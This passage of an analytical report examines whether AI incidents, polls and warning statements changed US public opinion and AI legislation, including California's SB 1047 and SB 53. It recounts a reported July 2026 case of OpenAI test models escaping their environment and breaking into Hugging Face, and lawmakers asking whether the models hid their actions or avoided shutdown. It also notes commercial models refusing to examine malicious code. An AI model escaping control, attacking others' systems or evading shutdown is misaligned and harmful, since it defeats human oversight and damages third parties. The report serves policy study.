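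They also tested campaign messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. People found messages about jobs and children most compelling and messages about existential risk least compelling. The test measured which messages people preferred, not whether any of them would change an opinion. A message about extinction could rank last and still slightly raise someone's estimate of the danger, as the headlines did in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments.

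### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, models OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. OpenAI called it an unprecedented cyber incident.

One of the few questions that a pollster asked both before and after the Hugging Face incident shows no increase in pessimism about AI. If incidents change opinion, this one should have been a good candidate, because AI systems had acted outside their developer's control and affected another company. In March 2026, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac University that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In the university's poll released on 30 September, 53% did. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points, so if the September sample was about as large,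 a change of less than 4.7 points could be chance. The larger change came before anyone had heard of the incident, when the share rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026.

The question may be poorly suited to measuring the incident's effect. A break-in at a technology company makes little difference to most people's daily lives, and someone could become more afraid of uncontrollable AI without changing their answer. Quinnipiac's September question about threats to human survival is more relevant to the incident, but the March release has no comparable figure. Even after the summer's news, people in September were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33%).

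Other polls that autumn found widespread unease about AI. In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 64% held that view. Without comparable figures from before July, neither result shows a change in opinion.

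YouGov did compare results from different dates when it reported rapidly rising concern in September, but even that rise cannot be attributed to the Hugging Face incident alone. The commentary *What Makes a Warning Shot?* recounts that Anthropic reviewed its own records after OpenAI's disclosure and found three similar incidents. Leaders of AI companies then called for a slowdown, and President Trump argued against one. People polled in September could have been reacting to any of these events.

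Surveying the same people before and after an incident would be a stronger test, and one panel came close to doing this. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,241 Americans in February and March 2026 and again between 16 June and 19 July. The second round ended just before OpenAI's disclosure, so it provides a baseline but does not measure the disclosure's effect. Annenberg does not appear to have published a later round.

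Over four months without a famous incident, opposition to building data centres in people's own area rose by 12.5 points among panel members interviewed twice (95% range 9.0 to 16.1). The share expecting AI to be bad for the country showed no detectable change (−1.4 points, range −5.1 to +2.3). A local dispute over data centres can apparently change opinion about the centres considerably without changing people's general view of AI.

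### Hearing of an event and being persuaded by it

Many people may never have heard of the Hugging Face incident. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August, in which conservative and liberal men and women listened to messages about AI risk and turned a dial to record their reactions as they listened. Most of these participants had not heard of the incident before their session, and many were horrified by it.

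In the July round, the script supported its claims about catastrophic risk with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the August round, Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident, and participants on both sides then found catastrophic risk plausible. This fits the objection some people raised to the CAIS statement in 2023, that AI was not a threat yet.

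The evidence for that change is weak. Engagious gives no group sizes and describes no control group, and focus groups are usually too small to represent anyone but their members. The August script also differed in other ways. It admitted that the risks sounded like science fiction, which may have made sceptics more receptive, and it replaced a poorly received claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising. Participants also heard the story as part of an argument for regulation, after a passage on familiar problems such as jobs and harm to children. People who saw the same facts in a short news item might not have been concerned.

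Support for regulation also did not seem to require greater belief in catastrophe. In the July round, participants backed six specific policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. In both rounds, conservatives favoured particular measures more than "more regulation" in general.

Even taken at face value, the Engagious result is compatible with Quinnipiac's flat figures. An incident's effect on national opinion depends on how many people hear of it and how many of those change their minds. If a quarter of adults hear of an incident and one in ten of them becomes more pessimistic, national opinion moves by 2.5 points, too little for a poll of 1,400 people to detect. If everyone heard of it and responded at the same rate, the shift would be 10 points, which a poll of that size would easily detect.

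The chatbot suicides seem to have become much better known. In focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, participants repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine as examples of the worst that could happen. The two boys' deaths are easier to retell than a break-in between two technology companies, and parents can see why they matter without knowing anything about AI.

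## What legislators cited in hearings and bills

Legislators seldom answer polls, but hearing transcripts and committee analyses show which events they cited as reasons to regulate AI. Their earlier proposals show whether they wanted regulation before those events.

### The Senate hearing of May 2023

On 16 May 2023, two weeks before the CAIS statement, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee questioned Sam Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor and critic of current AI. The chair, Richard Blumenthal, began by playing a clone of his voice reading remarks written by ChatGPT. He then asked the audience to imagine it endorsing Ukraine's surrender.

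Senators named few real incidents in the hearing transcribed in the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Mazie Hirono mentioned a viral fake picture of Donald Trump being arrested. Josh Hawley said IBM might lay off 7,800 people because of AI. Amy Klobuchar described a test in which ChatGPT was asked for a tweet about long lines at a polling place and wrote one directing voters to a made-up address. Richard Blumenthal said that harms such as housing discrimination and voice-cloning fraud had already happened, but gave no specific cases.

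Legislators cited social media far more often than AI incidents. At least six senators said Congress had failed to regulate it properly and should not repeat the mistake with AI. Lindsey Graham spoke of a child's suicide that followed bullying on an app. Much of the case for acting early on AI was therefore based on Congress's failure to regulate social media, which predated ChatGPT.

Some of the harms legislators cited were hypothetical. John Kennedy told the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use the technology to kill everyone, and asked what rules they would make. Hawley worried that campaigns or foreign governments could use language models to predict and steer voters' behaviour. Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman might have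 been thinking of jobs. Hawley asked whether the pause letter was right, but Blumenthal warned that America's adversaries would not wait, and Cory Booker said nobody was going to pause.

Marcus, a witness, cited more incidents than any senator did. One was a suicide in which a chatbot seemed to have played a part, but no senator asked him about it. Two years later, deaths of this kind were the subject of a Senate hearing.

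### The robocall, the suicides and new rules

The fake Biden robocall has the closest link to an official measure. On 8 February 2024, 18 days after the calls, the FCC announced that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on telephone calls, so callers generally need a person's consent to use them. The speed suggests that the robocall mattered, but it probably hastened a decision that was already on its way, because the FCC had opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls the previous November. The FCC was also only interpreting an existing law, which is much easier than passing a new one.

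Suicides by chatbot users affected legislation more slowly. California state senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 in January 2025, three months after Megan Garcia sued over her son's death, and Garcia campaigned for the bill. The law requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine. Adam Raine died after Padilla introduced the bill, so his death may have helped it pass but cannot have prompted it.

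Garcia and Raine's father testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 September 2025. California's legislature had passed SB 243 the week before, so their testimony cannot have affected that vote. In October, Hawley, who had chaired the hearing, introduced a federal bill with Blumenthal to ban AI companions for minors. In May 2023, Hawley had already proposed letting anyone harmed by AI sue the companies, and Blumenthal had called for testing, disclosure and liability. The deaths seem to have changed which harm they put first, since in 2023 Hawley had asked mostly about elections and Blumenthal had called job losses his biggest nightmare.

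On 13 October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children. The deaths had made the subject hard to ignore, but the legislature and the governor still disagreed about how far a law should go.

### The case for SB 1047

SB 1047, by California state senator Scott Wiener, was meant to prevent much larger harms, namely mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, for instance from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The June 2024 version would have required developers to write a safety plan before training a model, be able to shut the model down, and report dangerous incidents within 72 hours.

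These duties applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. The computing threshold was roughly ten times what had been used to train any model at the time. No past incident could have involved a model the bill covered, so its supporters had to rely mainly on forecasts.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis written for legislators before a vote, opens with a letter in which current and former OpenAI employees warned of risks up to human extinction. Its case for urgency quotes the pause letter and the CAIS statement and lists their best-known signatories, but names no particular incident. It also quotes a think tank, the Center for a New American Security, which argued that rules would almost certainly come too late if governments waited for concrete harm. The committee considered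 it "Possible, but unlikely" that GPT-4 could cause harm on the scale the bill addressed.

The warning statements did reach legislators, with help from the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which was one of the bill's sponsors. The idea of catastrophic risk was already familiar to the California legislature, which had endorsed the Asilomar principles in 2018. These guidelines by AI researchers described the risks as potentially catastrophic or existential.

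Wiener's statement in the analysis appealed to the "hard lessons" of a decade of unchecked technology, much as the senators in Washington had. One supporter, former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, did cite a past event involving AI. He said that in 2022 Microsoft had given an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without approval, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024). He believed SB 1047 would have prevented this or led an employee to report it. This may have been the same trial in which a user in India encountered the Sydney chatbot. As evidence for the bill, the event showed that a company could break its own safety rules, but it involved nothing close to mass casualties.

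Opponents mostly argued about timing and who should regulate. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the requirements "premature" and said they would duplicate federal work. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) said no amendment could fix the bill and asked for a national approach. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California urged Newsom to veto it, and former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi publicly opposed it a day later.

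The California legislature was not persuaded. The American Prospect reported that the state Senate had passed an earlier version 32 to 1 and that the first count in the Assembly was 41 to 9. Most legislators were evidently willing to regulate catastrophic AI risks before any catastrophe had happened.

### What the polls on SB 1047 asked

Supporters and opponents of California's SB 1047 both claimed public support. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) gives the questions and results of a poll of Californians that the campaign group AIPI ran in July 2024. AIPI polled Californians again in early August. A week later, the firm Bold Decision ran a poll that the California Chamber of Commerce promoted, described in Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024). AIPI released a third poll later in August, which The American Prospect reported. In September, AIPI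 wrote a questionnaire with Dean Ball, a researcher who was sceptical of regulating AI, and published the results as *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) reports a national poll that a sponsor of the bill commissioned from YouGov.

| Poll (2024) | Sample | Support | Oppose | What people read first |
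|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, 9 July | 1,000 Californians | 59% | 20% | For: AI could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Against: red tape, lost innovation, companies leaving |
| AIPI, 4–5 August | 1,000 California voters | 65% | 25% | Main question not in the press release |
| Bold Decision, 9–12 August | 1,005 likely California voters | 28% | 46% | Against: fines for startups, companies and jobs leaving. Nothing in favour |
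| AIPI, late August | Californians, number not given | 70% | Not given | Same description of the bill as in July |
| YouGov for a sponsor, 11–13 September | 1,136 US registered voters | 80% want it signed | Not given | Question not in the press release |
| AIPI and Ball, 13–14 September | 1,018 likely California voters | 62% | 25% | For: cyberattacks and biological weapons. Against: more concentrated power, harm to open-source AI |

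Support differs by 34 points between Bold Decision's poll and the joint poll, and the wording is the obvious reason. Bold Decision told people that the law would make small startups "potentially pay tens of millions of dollars in fines" if they didn't carry out "orders from state bureaucrats". It didn't mention any danger the bill was meant to prevent, or that the bill applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train, which few small startups could afford. In the previous question, it had told the same people that AI might bring California up to 11 million new jobs. Wiener called the survey a push poll, meaning one designed to spread a message. The Chamber replied that the wording came from the bill.

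AIPI's July question presented both sides, but it opened the opponents' case by saying they accused supporters of "fear mongering", which opponents themselves would be unlikely to lead with. The joint poll is the best of the six because a critic helped write it. It found 62% support, which is within the range of AIPI's own results. But it left out the argument that companies and jobs would leave the state, so it doesn't show how much that argument would have reduced support.

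AIPI's three summer polls, at 59%, 65% and 70%, suggest that support for the bill was growing. The 6-point rise between the first two could be chance, since the margin of error for the difference is about 7.1 points. The 11-point rise from the first poll in July to the third in late August probably wasn't chance, if the third poll was about as large as the others. But none of the published questions mentions an incident, so these polls don't show whether incidents increased support.

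Many people probably had no firm view. In AIPI's July poll, 59% supported the bill at the start, but later in the same survey only 47% wanted their representatives to vote for it, while 38% weren't sure. In addition, 47% said a legislator's support for the bill would make no difference to their own vote. A governor could conclude from those answers that a veto would do him little political harm.

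### Newsom's veto and SB 53

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not "wait for a major catastrophe", but said regulation "must be based on empirical evidence and science", according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024). He contrasted SB 1047 with bills he had just signed to address "specific known risks" such as deepfakes.

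Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* quotes Newsom's call for an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, which means evidence about where their abilities are heading rather than a record of incidents. He also objected to using size to choose which models to regulate. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported his argument that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

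The best-known incidents of that year supported his objection more than the case for the bill. For example, SB 1047 would not have addressed the cheaply made Biden robocall.

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to produce the analysis he wanted. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had criticised SB 1047. In their final report, in June 2025, the group described growing evidence that AI models could help novices with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and growing evidence for concerns about loss of control. They wrote that the evidence had grown since their March draft, and cited "concerning capability jumps" in the AI companies' own reports.

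Wiener built SB 53 on this work. *What They Are Saying*, a September 2025 press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, quotes the report's findings and cites no past AI incident. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) likewise describes what a model could do, such as help design the next pandemic. The new evidence was mainly test results and expert judgement about them. It was firmer than a signed statement, since anyone who doubts a test can try to repeat it, but it still concerned harm that had not happened.

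SB 53 passed the Senate 37 to 0 and the Assembly 45 to 7, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), and Newsom signed it. Better evidence may have helped, but SB 53 also required less of developers. Large developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days, but the bill creates no new liability for harm. Newsom could have found the 2024 evidence adequate for a bill this mild. SB 53 also requires companies to disclose cases where a model deceives them during testing in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. This requirement responds to the kind of behaviour that laboratories report, and will put more of that behaviour on the public record.

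### Citing an incident and being changed by it

In July 2026, the day after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let federal officials order a company to shut down an out-of-control model. Lieu said the bill addressed a model that had "gone rogue and escaped its guardrails" (Reuters, *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*, 2026). He was already worried about AI, having signed the CAIS statement three years earlier. The incident gave him a good time to propose the bill and a good example to cite, and it may have won him colleagues' attention.

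Before the disclosure, Senator Mark Warner had proposed that companies submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency for testing. Afterwards, he said the incident was "precisely why" such testing was needed. Greg Casar, who led 29 House Democrats in writing to OpenAI in August, had also been calling for regulation before the disclosure.

Ro Khanna, another signatory, had urged Newsom to veto SB 1047 in 2024. The letter, published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), calls for federal guardrails to prevent another such incident. Khanna's signature need not mean he changed his mind, since the letter doesn't mention a change and many opponents of SB 1047 had said that regulation should be federal.

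Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, publicly reversed her position. In June 2025 she agreed to a compromise that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for five years. She withdrew her support within days, saying that states had to be able to protect people, including children and artists, until Congress did. The Senate then removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. But her concerns predated the suicide lawsuits. At the May 2023 hearing she had pressed Altman about songwriters' rights, and she was already working with Blumenthal on a bill to protect children online.

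The Trump administration, which took office intending to leave the industry alone, seems to have changed course more substantially, and it did so before the Hugging Face incident. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, date the shift to April 2026, when Anthropic presented Mythos, a model so good at finding software weaknesses that it alarmed security officials and bank regulators. In June, after Amazon found a way around one model's safeguards, the government used export controls to take Anthropic's most advanced models off the market for two weeks. Officials were responding largely to a demonstration of what a model could do.

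The best first-hand account of an incident changing the direction of someone's work comes from Marcus, a witness who told senators in May 2023 that Sydney had been his "wakeup call". He had expected the chatbot to make things up, but he was shocked that Microsoft kept it running after Kevin Roose's article. He stopped writing mainly about technical questions so he could work on policy. But he had already criticized such systems for years, so Sydney changed his priorities more than his opinion of the technology.

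### Opposite lessons from the Hugging Face incident

Safety researchers took the break-in as a warning. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Kahn and Forlini that no human had been directing the models, nobody had intended the attack, and it had done real harm. Peter Wallich, formerly of Britain's AI Security Institute, called the incident "a clear warning shot" and said people had often dismissed this danger as science fiction.

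In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, published by the legal publication Lawfare, Klonick (2026) thinks this reading is too favorable to OpenAI. The company had lowered the models' safeguards for the test, and security experts suspected that it had also secured the test environment poorly. She argues that OpenAI used its apology to advertise its models by describing them as capable enough to escape. She fears that Congress will respond with a kill switch, which is meant for overly powerful models, when the real problem was OpenAI's carelessness. She would rather have incident reports, independent audits, security standards for internal tests and liability for harm to others.

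She makes a good point about OpenAI's incentives, but the two readings are less opposed in practice than she suggests. She notes that the AI Kill Switch Act would also require large companies to report safety incidents. In the same week, six House members from both parties proposed independent security audits for the developers of the most powerful models. Wallich, who saw it as a warning shot, agrees with her that existing rules mostly don't cover what companies do with models internally.

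People drew conflicting lessons about open models from the attack. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said his staff had needed an unrestricted open model to investigate it because commercial models refused to examine malicious code. He saw the incident as a reason for fewer restrictions. Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, expected governments to restrict open models further because attackers can use them too.

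In their letter, House Democrats ask OpenAI about both explanations. Some of the 23 questions concern the company's conduct, such as whether anyone had warned it and whether it was monitoring the test. Others concern whether the models' recorded reasoning shows them trying to hide what they were doing or avoid being shut down. If it does, better security would still have stopped the break-in, but Klonick would have a harder time blaming the company alone.
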